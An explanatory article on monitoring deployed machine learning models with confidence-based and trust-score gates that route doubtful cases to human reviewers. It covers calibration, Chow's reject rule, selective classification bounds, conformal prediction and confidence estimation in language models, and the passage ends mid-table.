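# Human feedback and rule-based gates for monitoring deployed machine learning models

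## What monitoring a deployed model involves

A machine learning model is a mathematical function that a computer has fitted to examples, such as past loan applications paired with a record of who repaid. A model is deployed when people use its outputs to make real decisions, such as which card payment to block or which X-ray to read first. Monitoring means recording the model's inputs and outputs while it is in use and checking them for signs of error. One design adds a gate, a rule that decides for each case whether to use the model's output directly or send the case to a person or a fallback. The people who receive those cases supply correct answers, which engineers use to repair the model.

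### From input to retraining

A hypothetical company that handles returned goods photographs each item, and a model assigns the item to one of four categories: resell, repair, recycle or destroy. If the item is a kettle, the input is the kettle's photograph. The model computes a number for each category, and the four numbers add up to 1. The largest is 0.83, for "resell", so "resell" is the output and 0.83 is the model's confidence, meaning the probability the model assigns to its chosen answer.

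The gate compares this score with a threshold, the value at which its decision changes, which the company has set at 0.90. A kettle with a confidence of 0.94 would have gone back on sale without anyone looking at it. This kettle scored 0.83, so the gate marks it as a flagged case, meaning one that is unsafe to accept automatically, and sends it to a reviewer. A reviewer is a person who decides a flagged case before anyone acts on the output. The reviewer picks the kettle up, finds a cracked base and chooses "recycle".

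The company keeps the photograph with the reviewer's answer. A correct answer attached to a case is a label, and a person who supplies labels for measurement or retraining is an annotator. Here one employee is both reviewer and annotator, as is common. Once a month the engineers add the newly labelled photographs to the old training data, retrain the model, and install the new version if it does better on a set of test photographs. The gate can use other scores instead of confidence, such as the trust score, which depends on how far a case lies from the training examples of different categories.

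A gate works on single cases, whereas much monitoring software works on batches, comparing last week's inputs with the training data and raising an alarm when the two differ by more than a set amount. A common measure is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic. For every possible value of an input, such as an item's weight, the software computes the share of cases at or below that value in each data set, and the statistic is the largest difference between the two shares. Such comparisons can run beside the model without delaying its answers. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde, 2026) describes a phishing detector whose monitor detected a change in the data within 18 seconds, while each prediction took about 50 milliseconds. Engineers learn from such an alarm that the data have changed, but not which predictions are wrong.

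### Changing data and missing labels

A model tends to do well on data that resemble its training data, but after deployment it will eventually receive data that differ, a problem called distribution shift. The company might start accepting furniture when the model was trained only on appliances, so that the inputs change (data drift). Or it might stop repairing cheap kettles, so that the same photograph now requires a different answer (concept drift). *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025), a review of 136 studies, lists both among the causes of declining accuracy, along with data faults such as missing values and wrong formats. *A Human-Centric Perspective on Model Monitoring* (Shergadwala, Lakkaraju and Kenthapadi, 2022) gives the example of a measurement that switches from feet to yards. The model can still return a normal-looking answer when given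 the wrong number.

In *Monitoring and Observability of Machine Learning Systems*, Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2025) describe machine learning systems as failing silently, making wrong decisions without crashing or producing an error message. Nirujan and colleagues point out that processor and memory readings can stay normal while accuracy falls.

Correct labels often arrive too late for an engineer to count a deployed model's errors each day. A lender, for example, may wait years to learn whether a borrower defaults. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, names the lack of good reference labels as a notable barrier to checking whether a system still works. The report draws on three workshops and 87 papers and deals mainly with generative AI, but it describes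 its concepts as relevant to other machine learning.

Some labels never become available, because acting on a prediction can remove the evidence of whether it was correct. If a hospital treats a patient whom a model has marked as high-risk and the patient stays well, nobody can tell whether the treatment worked or the prediction was wrong. The focus groups of Leest and colleagues gave a commercial example, in which a system that recommends one article never records how the reader would have responded to another. In the warehouse, if the model sends a good radio to be destroyed, nobody can inspect it afterwards. A hospital could in principle leave a random group of high-risk patients untreated and compare outcomes, but Nirujan and colleagues note that ethics and regulation may forbid this. They also describe a substitute from radiology. A language model extracts diagnoses from radiologists'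 written reports, and software compares them with the imaging model's output, although the extracted diagnoses can be wrong.

*Understanding Practitioners' Perspectives on Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Grundy and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 91 practitioners and concluded that unavailable labels were not a major concern. This is weak evidence that labels are easy to get. Only 34% of the participants, about 31 people, answered the question about challenges, and they complained mostly of workload, false alarms and difficult set-up. Their answers may reflect what their teams chose to monitor, since a team that mainly watches response times and server load needs few labels.

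### Calibration and ranking

Without labels, engineers have to rely on a score they can compute immediately, and the obvious candidate is the model's confidence. Its two important properties are calibration and ranking. Calibration is how closely confidence matches the share of answers that are right. If a model is perfectly calibrated, P(right | confidence = *p*) = *p*, meaning that a share *p* of the answers given confidence *p* are right. Ranking depends only on whether right answers tend to get higher scores than wrong ones. A model can have either property without the other, as four invented items show.

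| Item | Confidence | Model's answer | Confidence after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lamp | 0.99 | right | 0.75 |
| Radio | 0.97 | right | 0.60 |
| Toaster | 0.93 | wrong | 0.35 |
| Chair | 0.90 | wrong | 0.30 |

The model's average confidence is about 0.95 but it is right only half the time, so it is poorly calibrated. (Four cases are far too few to measure calibration reliably, but they are enough to illustrate the arithmetic.) The ranking is perfect, because both right answers score above both wrong ones. A threshold of 0.95 accepts the lamp and the radio and flags the toaster and the chair. The last column shows the scores if an engineer corrects them so that their average matches the share of right answers. The order stays the same, and a threshold of 0.50 on the corrected scores accepts and flags the same items.

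A model that gives all four items a confidence of 0.50 and gets half of them right is perfectly calibrated, but no threshold can separate its right answers from its wrong ones.

Two quantities describe what a given threshold does. Coverage is the share of cases the gate lets the model decide alone, and selective risk is the error rate among those accepted cases:

coverage = accepted cases ÷ all cases

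selective risk = wrong accepted cases ÷ accepted cases

With the original scores, a threshold of 0.95 gives a coverage of 50% and a selective risk of zero. At 0.92 the gate also accepts the toaster, which raises coverage to 75% and selective risk to one in three. At 0.90 the gate accepts everything, and half of what it accepts is wrong.

Calibration matters when someone has to choose the threshold. A manager who will tolerate one error in ten might take a confidence of 0.90 literally, set the threshold there, and get one error in two. Taking it literally would have been safe with calibrated scores. With badly calibrated scores, the company has to find a threshold by trying several values on labelled cases. Once the threshold is set, the gate needs only the ranking, provided that distribution shift does not move the scores. Suppose new lighting in the warehouse raises the four confidences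 to 0.995, 0.985, 0.96 and 0.94. The ranking is still perfect, but the old threshold of 0.95 now accepts the toaster.

### The four outcomes of a gate

In practice, some right answers get low scores and some wrong ones get high scores. Suppose the company processes 1,000 items in one week, the model gets 900 right, and the gate flags 200.

| | Gate accepts | Gate flags |
|---|---|---|
| Model right | 770 | 130 |
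| Model wrong | 30 | 70 |

Coverage is 80%, and selective risk is 30 in 800, or 3.75%. The 770 items that are right and accepted are the benefit of using the model. The 130 that are right but flagged take up reviewers' time without changing the output. The 70 that are wrong and flagged are the errors the gate is meant to catch, though catching them still depends on the reviewer seeing what is wrong. The remaining 30 are wrong but accepted. If the gate uses confidence, these are confident errors, meaning wrong outputs with high model confidence.

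The company cannot see those 30 errors. Its records for the week show 800 acceptances, 130 confirmations by reviewers and 70 corrections, and they would be the same if the model had got 300 of the accepted items wrong. Some errors come to light later, when a customer sends back a broken kettle. But nobody sends back a radio that the company destroyed by mistake, so complaints undercount the errors by an unknown amount. The error rate among flagged cases is 35%, but those cases were flagged because their scores were low, so the rate is little help in estimating errors among cases with high scores. To measure selective risk in use, the company needs an audit sample of cases drawn at random, including accepted ones, for people to label.

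### Monitoring in practice

In the early 2020s, when the field was new, Shergadwala and colleagues interviewed 13 practitioners about what they wanted from monitoring. All 13 considered both model performance and data drift things to monitor. They wanted few alerts, each with a clear action attached, and one said that a midnight call about nonexistent drift would make them angry. They also wanted people, rather than software, to decide on retraining.

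In a more recent survey by Naveed and colleagues, 77% of respondents monitored their systems. Of all respondents, 47% used automated techniques, 19% monitored by hand, 9% relied on user feedback, and only 2% combined these methods. Simple thresholds were common. About 40% of participants needed between three days and more than a week to find and fix a problem. At the imaginary warehouse's 1,000 items a week, a delay that long would let hundreds more cases through. The respondents came largely through LinkedIn and a paid recruitment site, and more than a third lived in Pakistan, so the percentages may not represent the industry as a whole.

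Teams also find it easier to record a model's predictions than what happens afterwards. Of the seven focus groups in the study by Leest and colleagues, six tracked summaries of predictions, such as the share of positive answers, and four tracked outcomes.

Researchers have responded to missing labels mostly with methods that don't need them. Nearly half the studies in the review by Naveed and colleagues need no labels while the system runs. To estimate performance, these methods track the model's confidence, compare its answers with those of a second model for the same task, or train a separate model to predict the first one's errors. Only four of the 136 studies name human feedback in monitoring as a goal. In several studies, engineers must set thresholds by hand, and the studies that rely on experts for labels assume that the experts are always correct. Only about 13% of the studies are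 evaluations in an industrial setting, so most of the proposed monitors have not been tested under working conditions. The review does not cover large language models.

People cannot check everything. Participants in the workshops behind the report by Rao and colleagues worried about the cost of human review and how to keep it going as systems gain users, and they saw a need for agreed thresholds that would trigger a correction. Nirujan and colleagues, who reviewed 44 studies of responsible AI in machine learning operations, also observe that constant manual checking is expensive and tiring, and that reviewers differ over what counts as correct. They call for "selective human oversight" but leave open when a person should step in, which cases should come first, who should review them, how to settle disagreements, and how to feed the answers back into the system.

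There are four views on how to fill that gap. The first is that the model's own confidence is a good enough score for the gate. The second is that each prediction needs an independent check, since a model that errs may also be wrong about its own reliability. The third is that annotators should work with checkers, automated components that examine a model's inputs or outputs for signs of error, so that each improves the other. The fourth is that monitoring should not rely on human reviewers. Proponents of these views disagree about which errors pass the gate unnoticed, whether reviewers correct the errors they are shown, whether fixed thresholds or learned referral makes better use of review time, and whether feedback keeps the model accurate or makes it less so.

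## The case for gating on the model's own confidence

A classifier produces a confidence score along with its answer, so a gate on that score needs no second model, adds no delay and uses no labels while it runs. People who favour this design accept that confidence is imperfect. They argue that a gate depends mainly on how the scores rank the answers, so some labelled cases are enough to find a threshold that keeps errors under a chosen limit.

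In *Design Patterns for Machine Learning Based Systems with Human-in-the-Loop*, Andersen and Maalej (2023) describe "active moderation", a gate that leaves only the uncertain cases to people. It suits tasks where the model alone is not accurate enough and more training data would not fix the problem, because accuracy levels off as the training set grows. Their example is an online forum deciding whether to block a user. In active learning, by contrast, software picks the cases whose labels would improve the model most, whether or not anyone needs a decision on them.

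Andersen and Maalej list two weaknesses of active moderation. The gate cannot catch every error, and getting close to perfect accuracy takes a lot of manual work. How much of that work is worthwhile depends on how serious the consequences of an error are.

### Chow's rule

Chow, in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), worked out the best rule for deciding when a recognition system should decline to answer. Suppose a review costs *r*, an error costs *e*, and the model's answer is right with probability *p*. Sending the case to a reviewer costs *r* whatever the model's answer was. Accepting the answer costs nothing if it is right and *e* if it is wrong, which averages *e*(1 − *p*). The review is cheaper when

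*r* < *e*(1 − *p*), or equivalently *p* < 1 − *r*/*e*.

If a review costs £1 and an error costs £20, the threshold is 1 − 1/20 = 0.95. Accepting an answer with 0.94 confidence would cost £1.20 on average, so the company should pay for the review. At 0.97 the average cost is 60p, so the company should accept the answer. If errors cost only £5, the threshold falls to 0.80.

The rule assumes that *p* is the true probability and that the reviewer never makes mistakes (fallible reviewers change the calculation, as a later section shows). This version also assumes that all errors are equally bad, although selling a cracked kettle is presumably worse than recycling a sound one.

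The probability only has to be accurate enough to put each case on the correct side of the threshold. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives a two-category example with a threshold of 0.8, where the gate accepts the answer whether the true probability is 0.88 or 0.96. But if the warehouse's model is right about only 90% of the items to which it gives a confidence of 0.96, the warehouse accepts items it should review, at an average cost of £2 each, twice the price of a review. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) showed that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the probabilities contain errors, and proposed a separate threshold for each category. That would help the warehouse if its model were overconfident about "resell" but not about "destroy".

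### Choosing a threshold from labelled cases

Many organisations cannot quantify *e*. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, give the example of an autopilot that hands control back to the driver, where it is hard to assign a cost to either outcome. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) describes an alternative that needs no costs, which is to set a limit on selective risk and find the gate with the highest coverage within that limit. A company with a fixed number of reviewers can instead start from coverage. As *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) explains, the threshold is then a percentile of the confidences on held-out data (labelled cases not used in training). If reviewers can handle 200 items in every 1,000, the threshold is the 20th percentile.

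A risk-coverage curve shows the tradeoff available at each confidence threshold. An engineer sorts the held-out cases from highest to lowest confidence, lowers the threshold one case at a time, and plots selective risk against coverage. If the score ranks cases well, the curve starts near zero and climbs to the model's overall error rate at full coverage, whereas a useless score gives a roughly flat curve at that error rate.

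Reading a threshold straight off the curve is risky because the held-out sample may have contained unusually few errors. Geifman and El-Yaniv's algorithm accounts for this possibility. It takes *m* held-out cases, a target for selective risk, and a small number δ, the acceptable probability that the true risk exceeds the bound the algorithm returns.

1. Sort the held-out cases by confidence.
2. Use the confidence of the middle case as a trial threshold. Count the *n* cases it accepts and the *w* wrong answers among them.
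3. Compute an upper bound *b* on the true selective risk.
4. If *b* is below the target, try a lower threshold. Otherwise try a higher one. Each round halves the range still to be searched.
5. After *k* = log₂ *m* rounds (rounded up), return the final threshold and its bound.

The bound in step 3 is the value of *b* that solves

Σ C(*n*, *j*) *b*^*j* (1 − *b*)^(*n* − *j*) = δ/*k*, summing over *j* from 0 to *w*.

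The left side is the probability of seeing *w* or fewer errors in *n* cases if the true error rate is *b*. The solution is the error rate at which a result this good has probability δ/*k*. The algorithm divides δ by *k* because it tries *k* thresholds, and any of them could look good by luck.

With 1,000 held-out items and δ = 0.05, *k* is 10 and δ/*k* is 0.005. If a threshold accepts 300 items with no errors, the bound is about 1.8%. If it accepts 800 items with 30 errors, an observed rate of 3.75%, the bound is just under 6%.

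Geifman and El-Yaniv tested the algorithm on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, with a network that misclassified about 6.5% of the photographs. They set δ to 0.001 and used roughly 5,000 labelled photographs to choose each threshold and another 5,000 to test it.

| Target for selective risk | Coverage on test photographs | Selective risk on test photographs |
|---|---|---|
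| 1% | 78.6% | 0.9% |
| 2% | 84.7% | 1.5% |
| 5% | 96.0% | 4.9% |

They also compared plain confidence with a more compute-intensive score, which measures how much the network's answer varies over many runs with random parts switched off. The two scores did equally well on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, a larger and harder collection, plain confidence was clearly better, with a 10% error rate at 60% coverage, against more than 20% for the other score. The networks are old, but the algorithm does not depend on the network. *Learn then Test* (2021) uses the same kind of binomial calculation to test thresholds, and *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) derives a guarantee for a simpler procedure that picks the lowest threshold satisfying the risk limit.

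The guarantee holds only if future cases come from the same distribution as the held-out ones, the labels are correct, and the model has not changed since the engineers chose the threshold. The first condition matters most. If the engineers chose the threshold on kettles and toasters, the guarantee does not apply to furniture. A later section covers what happens under such a shift. The guarantee also applies only to the average, so a selective risk of 2% over all accepted items could include a risk of 10% on radios.

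The guarantee does not require good confidence scores. If the scores rank badly, the algorithm may find no threshold that meets the target. It then returns a bound above the target, which the engineers can see before deployment. The best argument for this view is probably that poor scores lead to more reviews rather than hidden errors, as long as the data stay the same.

### Conformal prediction

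Conformal prediction replaces the model's single answer with a set of answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability, such as 90%. To build these sets, an engineer at the warehouse could take 99 held-out items and give each a nonconformity score, equal to 1 minus the probability the model assigned to the item's right category. An item whose right category got a probability of 0.95, for example, scores 0.05. The engineer sorts the scores from lowest to highest and takes the 90th, which might be 0.80. The set for each new item then contains every category that would score 0.80 or less, meaning every category to which the model assigns a probability of at least 0.20.

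This works because a new item from the same source, ranked with the other 99, is equally likely to take any of the 100 places. It has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, and whenever it is, the set contains its correct category. In general, with *n* held-out items and an allowed miss rate of α, the engineer takes the score at position (*n* + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.

A simple gate accepts the answer if the set contains exactly one category and refers the item to a reviewer otherwise. A toaster with 0.55 for "resell" and 0.35 for "repair" gets both categories, so it goes to a reviewer. The cracked kettle from the previous section had 0.83 for "resell", and the other three categories shared the remaining 0.17. Its set would contain only "resell", and the gate would accept the wrong answer as one of the misses that the 90% allows.

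Those misses may be concentrated among the accepted cases. If 500 of 1,000 items get single-category sets and all 100 misses fall among them, a fifth of the accepted answers are wrong. *Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2025) addresses this with two thresholds. One determines which cases are accepted, and the other sets the size of their prediction sets so that the risk limit applies to the accepted cases.

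### Careful Judge

With both methods, retraining the model on reviewers' labels could improve it, but it also changes the model's confidences, so the old threshold loses its guarantee. Engineers also can't simply choose a new threshold using the reviewed cases, because the gate selected those cases for being doubtful. *Careful Judge* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) presents a system called CARE that keeps learning from reviewers and adjusts its threshold as it learns. It handles yes-or-no decisions and works with any model that outputs a probability.

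CARE first corrects that probability. It fits a Gaussian process to the differences between the model's answers and people's. A Gaussian process is a statistical method that estimates a value for a new case from the values for similar cases. If reviewers have often overruled a driving model at one junction, CARE shifts the probability at similar junctions. The confidence is the larger of *p* and 1 − *p*, where *p* is the corrected probability of "yes".

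To set the threshold, CARE keeps several copies of the corrected model, each fitted with a different portion of the human labels left out, and tests each copy on a case from that portion. A right answer scores 0 and a wrong answer scores the copy's confidence, so confident errors get the highest scores. CARE then weights the scores to account for how earlier decisions selected the reviewed cases.

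With only two possible labels, the prediction set can be turned into a confidence threshold. If the model's answer is "safe", CARE accepts it when the set excludes "unsafe", which happens when the confidence is higher than a share of 1 − ε/2 of the weighted scores, where ε is the risk limit. For a limit of 5%, that share is 97.5%. CARE uses only the scores of copies that agree with the current answer, and it adds a margin if the main model is more confident than those copies. If the agreeing copies hold less than 97.5% of the weight at this limit, the threshold becomes infinite and a person decides. The threshold therefore changes over time as the copies learn, and from case to case because the copies agree more about some cases than others.

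Zhang and colleagues prove that the probability of a wrong final decision is at most ε at every step if the cases are independent draws from one unchanging distribution and reviewers are always right. The limit covers all final decisions, including reviewers' decisions, which count as correct, so it is looser than the same limit on selective risk.

The experiments compared CARE with a gate that sets its threshold once, by conformal prediction on the model's raw confidence, and never learns. The risk limit in these results was 5%.

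| Task | Cases | Referred by fixed gate | Referred by CARE | CARE's final error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting collisions in driving | 10,000 | 50.3% | 26.6% | 4.4% |
| Detecting hate speech (Perspective detector) | 7,054 | 54.0% | 21.5% | 3.7% |
| Spotting workplace hazards on video | 1,100 | 57.1% | 21.7% | 3.8% |
| Deciding whether a robot should act | 1,437 | 90.5% | 50.8% | 4.8% |

In the driving task, CARE referred fewer cases over time, from 43.8% of the first 1,000 to 25.6% of the last 1,000, while the corrected model's own error rate fell from 13.1% to 8.6%. CARE was also less sensitive than the fixed gate to poor confidence scores. In the hazard task, the researchers measured confidence either from the probability of the model's answer or by asking the model afterwards whether it was confident. The second method was worse at ranking right answers above wrong ones. With a risk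 limit of 2.5%, switching to it raised the fixed gate's referrals by 28 percentage points but barely changed CARE's.

Among eight hate speech detectors, the average final error ranged from 3.71% to 5.31%, so CARE slightly exceeded the limit with at least one of them. In the driving task, final errors made up 4.4% of all cases, or about 5.9% of those CARE decided without review. The researchers also used approximations that the main theorem does not cover. Instead of live reviewers, they used the benchmark's labels and, in the driving task, a more detailed simulation, so the assumption of perfect reviewers held by construction. CARE is still good evidence that a confidence threshold can keep working under continual learning, although its score includes a correction learned from people and so is no longer purely the model's own.

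### Confidence in language models

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and there is no single probability for the whole answer. Engineers usually estimate the model's confidence from the token probabilities, from the agreement between several answers to the same question, or by asking the model to rate its confidence as a number.

The usual token score multiplies the probabilities of the *n* tokens in the answer and takes the *n*th root, so that long answers don't score lower just for being long. Two tokens with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4 give √0.36 = 0.6. The score needs no extra call to the model, but *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) notes that many companies that sell access to language models hide the token probabilities.

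The prompt before an answer also affects how well token probabilities separate right answers from wrong ones. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, took fixed answers from five small open models and read their token probabilities after different prompts. They used AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The average AUROC was 0.57 after a bare question and 0.76 after the prompt that had originally produced the answers, compared with 0.70 for the models' stated confidence. A gate that reads the probabilities as the model writes its answer automatically uses the original prompt, which gave the better ranking.

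Measuring agreement means asking a model the same question several times and counting how many answers match the most common one. This takes several times the compute, and a model can repeat the same mistake. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed 265,000 answers from OpenAI's older GPT-4.1 family to difficult science and mathematics questions. Agreement correlated with correctness in every comparison, but weakly. On the science questions, the majority answer was still wrong 48% of the time when at least 80% of GPT-4.1's answers agreed, so a gate that accepted such answers would be of little use.

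Asking a model to state its confidence as a number takes little compute and works with any model. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (Meyer, Rossi and colleagues, 2026) reports a small test comparing this method with agreement between three further answers. On 100 trivia questions, stated confidence reached an AUROC of 0.96 for one model and 0.94 for another, against 0.77 and 0.79 for agreement. These figures are rough because the two models made only nine and eight errors.

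Stated confidence tends to be too high. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models and found an average stated confidence of 88% and an accuracy of 79%. The models were most overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones. A small model's stated confidence may be almost useless to a gate. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), models with 3 to 9 billion parameters state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether they are right or wrong.

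Some evidence suggests that better models give more reliable confidence scores. *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (Tao, Dong and colleagues, 2025) compared 80 models and found that larger ones, and those that reason at length before answering, generally had more reliable confidence. The best score in the study came from using a second language model to convert hedging words, such as "probably", into a number. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) asked 15 models for their confidence on 200 multiple-choice questions. The best two matched a human volunteer, but five did worse than random guessing with a stated confidence of 25% would have, and one of the newest models had the worst result.

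A model's confidence can help rank problems even when it is poorly calibrated. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose open conjectures that it gave at least a 50% chance of resolving. Over the 87 problems in the main analysis, its average stated chance was 62%, but it resolved only nine, or 10%. Its stated chances still ranked the problems better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.71. The model resolved 4 of the 17 problems to which it gave a chance of 75% or more, and 5 of the other 70. Such a score can help a mathematician decide what to try first, but it could not support a gate that accepts answers unchecked, because the model failed to resolve most of the problems even in the higher-confidence group.

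Engineers can improve these scores. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that extra training on confidence cut the average gap between confidence and accuracy from about 18 to 10 percentage points on familiar kinds of question, and from 31 to 18 on unfamiliar ones. For these results, the researchers averaged the stated confidence of answers that agreed. Wang and Zhang compared 24 methods that need only a model's outputs. No method was best in every condition, but those that combine several signals did well in most.

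Whichever score they use, engineers need labelled cases to choose a threshold for their own model and task. Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, gave several models the same chart-reading questions. Average stated confidence was 98% for both GPT-5.6-sol and Gemini-3.1-Pro, but GPT-5.6-sol was right 97% of the time and Gemini-3.1-Pro only 84%, so a threshold that is safe for one could be unsafe for the other. Even for a single model, between 4% and 9% of the decisions at a threshold of 0.8 changed when Meyer and colleagues used an equivalent prompt to ask for confidence in the same answers.

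## The case for an independent check on each prediction

A gate that relies on the model's confidence accepts every confident error, so people who favour an independent check look for evidence other than the model's own score. Some of it comes from the training data. If the model labels an item "resell" but the item resembles training examples that people labelled "repair", a checker can flag the prediction however confident the model is. Engineers can also turn knowledge of the task into rules, such as a rule that a car cannot vanish for a fraction of a second.

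### The trust score

*To Trust Or Not To Trust A Classifier* (Jiang, Kim and colleagues, 2018) proposed the trust score, which compares the model's answer with the labels of nearby training examples. It works with any classifier, because it needs only the model's answer and a way to measure the distance between cases. Each case is a list of numbers, such as the raw pixels of a photograph or the values in one of a neural network's inner layers, and the distance is usually the straight-line distance between two lists.

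Before deployment, the algorithm removes outliers from each category, since a single mislabelled example could make a wrong answer look well supported.

1. For each training example, find its radius, meaning the smallest distance within which its category has at least *k* examples, counting the example itself. Examples in crowded regions have small radii.
2. Choose a fraction α of examples that the filter may remove, and find the smallest cut-off that at most this fraction of the radii exceed.
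3. Keep the examples whose radius is no larger than the cut-off.

For each new case, the algorithm then measures the distance to the nearest remaining example of the predicted category and to the nearest remaining example of any other category, and divides one by the other:

trust score = distance to nearest other category ÷ distance to predicted category

A score above 1 means that the case lies closer to the predicted category than to any other.

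Suppose the warehouse's software reduces each photograph to one number for visible damage. The training data contain five "resell" items at 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 1.3 and 2.2, and the last is a damaged item that an annotator mislabelled. With *k* = 2, an item's radius is the distance to its nearest neighbour, which is 0.1 for the first four items and 0.9 for the fifth. With α = 0.2, the filter may remove one item in five, so the cut-off is 0.1 and the filter removes the mislabelled item. The "repair" items lie at 2.5, 2.6, 2.7, 2.8 and 2.9, and the filter keeps all five. The other two categories lie further away.

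A customer returns a hairdryer with a damage value of 2.1, and the model predicts "resell" with a confidence of 0.96. The nearest remaining "resell" item is 0.8 away and the nearest "repair" item is 0.4 away, so the trust score is 0.4 ÷ 0.8 = 0.5. A confidence gate with a threshold of 0.90 would accept the prediction, whereas a trust score gate with a threshold of 1 would flag it. Without the filter, the nearest "resell" item would have been the mislabelled one, 0.1 away, and the score would have been 4.

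Jiang and colleagues do not say how to set the threshold. Engineers can choose it from labelled cases, as they would a confidence threshold, because the binomial bound in the previous section works for any score. The labelled cases must not be among the stored training examples, because each would be at distance zero from itself.

### What a low trust score means

Jiang and colleagues compare the model with the Bayes-optimal classifier, which always picks the most probable category for a given input. They prove that, with enough training data, it is very likely that a trust score far enough below 1 means the two disagree and a score far enough above 1 means they agree. The result holds for all inputs and all classifiers at once.

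The theorem's main assumption is that if a case is closer to one category's dense region than to another's by a set margin, the closer category is also the more probable one. An engineer would mostly want to know whether this holds for a particular task, but the theorem shows only that the algorithm can find the dense regions from a limited sample.

Jiang and colleagues also point out that disagreeing with the best possible classifier is different from being wrong. Suppose that 60% of the kettles that look a certain way in photographs work, and 40% have a hidden electrical fault and belong in "recycle". The best prediction from the photograph alone is "resell", which is wrong 40% of the time. That prediction can get a high trust score for every one of these kettles, while a prediction of "recycle" gets a low score even though it is right 40% of the time. A calibrated confidence of 0.60 would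 have flagged all of these kettles, so confidence and the trust score can catch different errors (the next section describes a rule that combines them).

The theory also suggests why the score may work poorly when many numbers describe each case. If there are *D* numbers per case and *n* training examples, the bound on the error in locating a dense region shrinks no faster than *n*^(−1/(2*D*)). Halving that term takes 16 times as much data when *D* is 2, and about a trillion times as much when *D* is 20. Jiang and colleagues prove a faster rate for data that vary in only a few underlying ways. Photographs of kettles might be an example, since most random arrangements of pixels do not look like a kettle.

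Their experiments only partly supported this hope. On five standard data sets with fairly few inputs, they tested neural networks, random forests (collections of decision trees) and logistic regression, a simple statistical model. They ranked the predictions by score and counted how many of the highest-ranked were right and how many of the lowest-ranked were wrong. The trust score consistently did better than the model's confidence, but its advantage shrank as they trained a network to higher accuracy. On larger collections of images, the trust score gave little or no improvement, even after they compressed the network's inner values to 20 numbers per image. They called the result on CIFAR-100, which has 100 categories of small photographs, essentially negative.

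### Successors to the trust score

Later researchers tried to use evidence from neighbours while relying less on a fixed formula. In *Birds of a Feather Trust Together*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2022) found that whether the trust score or confidence worked better depended on both the task and the model. For logistic regression on a letter-recognition task, the trust score had an AUROC of 0.96, against 0.85 for confidence. For a random forest on the same task, confidence scored higher, at 0.94 against 0.91. Confidence also did better with all three types of model they tried for predicting credit card defaults, a task where people with similar records often behave differently.

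Their own method, NeighborAgg, finds the nearest training examples in every category and converts each distance into a similarity. A small neural network, trained on labelled cases, then combines these similarities with the model's probabilities. On the letter task, NeighborAgg reached 0.99 for logistic regression and 0.96 for the random forest. In a test on satellite data, it gave more weight to the model's probability for categories where it gave less weight to the neighbours. This improves the results but makes the check less independent, because the score again includes the model's own probabilities.

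Another way to deal with the faulty kettles is to count past mistakes on similar cases. *Localized Uncertainty Quantification in Random Forests via Proximities* (2025) describes a score that does this for random forests. Each tree in a forest learns from a random part of the training data, so the trees that never saw an example can predict its category. The score for a new case depends on how often these predictions were wrong for similar examples. If the forest had misclassified 40% of the similar kettles, this score would reflect that, but the original trust score might not.

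The trust score is less independent than it looks when engineers compute it from the model's own inner layers. If the network represents a cracked kettle in almost the same way as a sound one, the distances will repeat the network's mistake. *To Trust Or Not To Trust Your Vision-Language Model's Prediction* (Dong, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes TrustVLM, a checker that can use a second image model. It checks vision-language models, which classify a photograph by comparing it with written descriptions of the categories. TrustVLM uses the second model to average 16 example images from each category into a prototype. It then adds the main model's confidence to the similarity between the new photograph and the prototype of the predicted category. Over 17 data sets, this raised AUROC by up to 9% compared with existing scores. TrustVLM can also use the main model's own image component, but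 a stronger separate one can improve the results.

Distance alone can do worse than confidence. In *ShiftGuard*, Gogulapati (2026) trained a network on CIFAR-10 and measured how far each test photograph lay from the average of its predicted category. This distance had an AUROC of 0.82, against 0.92 for confidence, and adding it to two measures of confidence lowered their combined AUROC from 0.92 to 0.88. With only 250 labelled photographs for choosing a threshold, no gate that used the distance could guarantee an error rate below 5%. The test covered one network, and the measure lacks the trust score's comparison with other categories, so the results are better evidence about simple distances than about the trust score.

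Trust scores can also improve conformal prediction, whose misses tend to fall on cases where the model is confidently wrong. *Conformal Prediction Sets with Improved Conditional Coverage using Trust Scores* (Kaur, Jordan and Alaa, 2025) therefore replaces the single threshold with a formula based on a case's confidence and trust score, fitted on labelled cases. The formula allows a larger set when past cases with similar scores had many misses.

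They grouped test cases by confidence and trust score. For each group, they calculated the share of sets that contained the right answer and measured how far it was from the 90% target. The table gives the average gap in percentage points and the average number of categories in a set. Places365 contains photographs of scenes. In the "uneven" versions, some categories have far fewer training images than others.

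| Data set | Gap, standard method | Gap, with trust score | Set size, standard method | Set size, with trust score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 6.4 | 4.4 | 4.3 | 22.4 |
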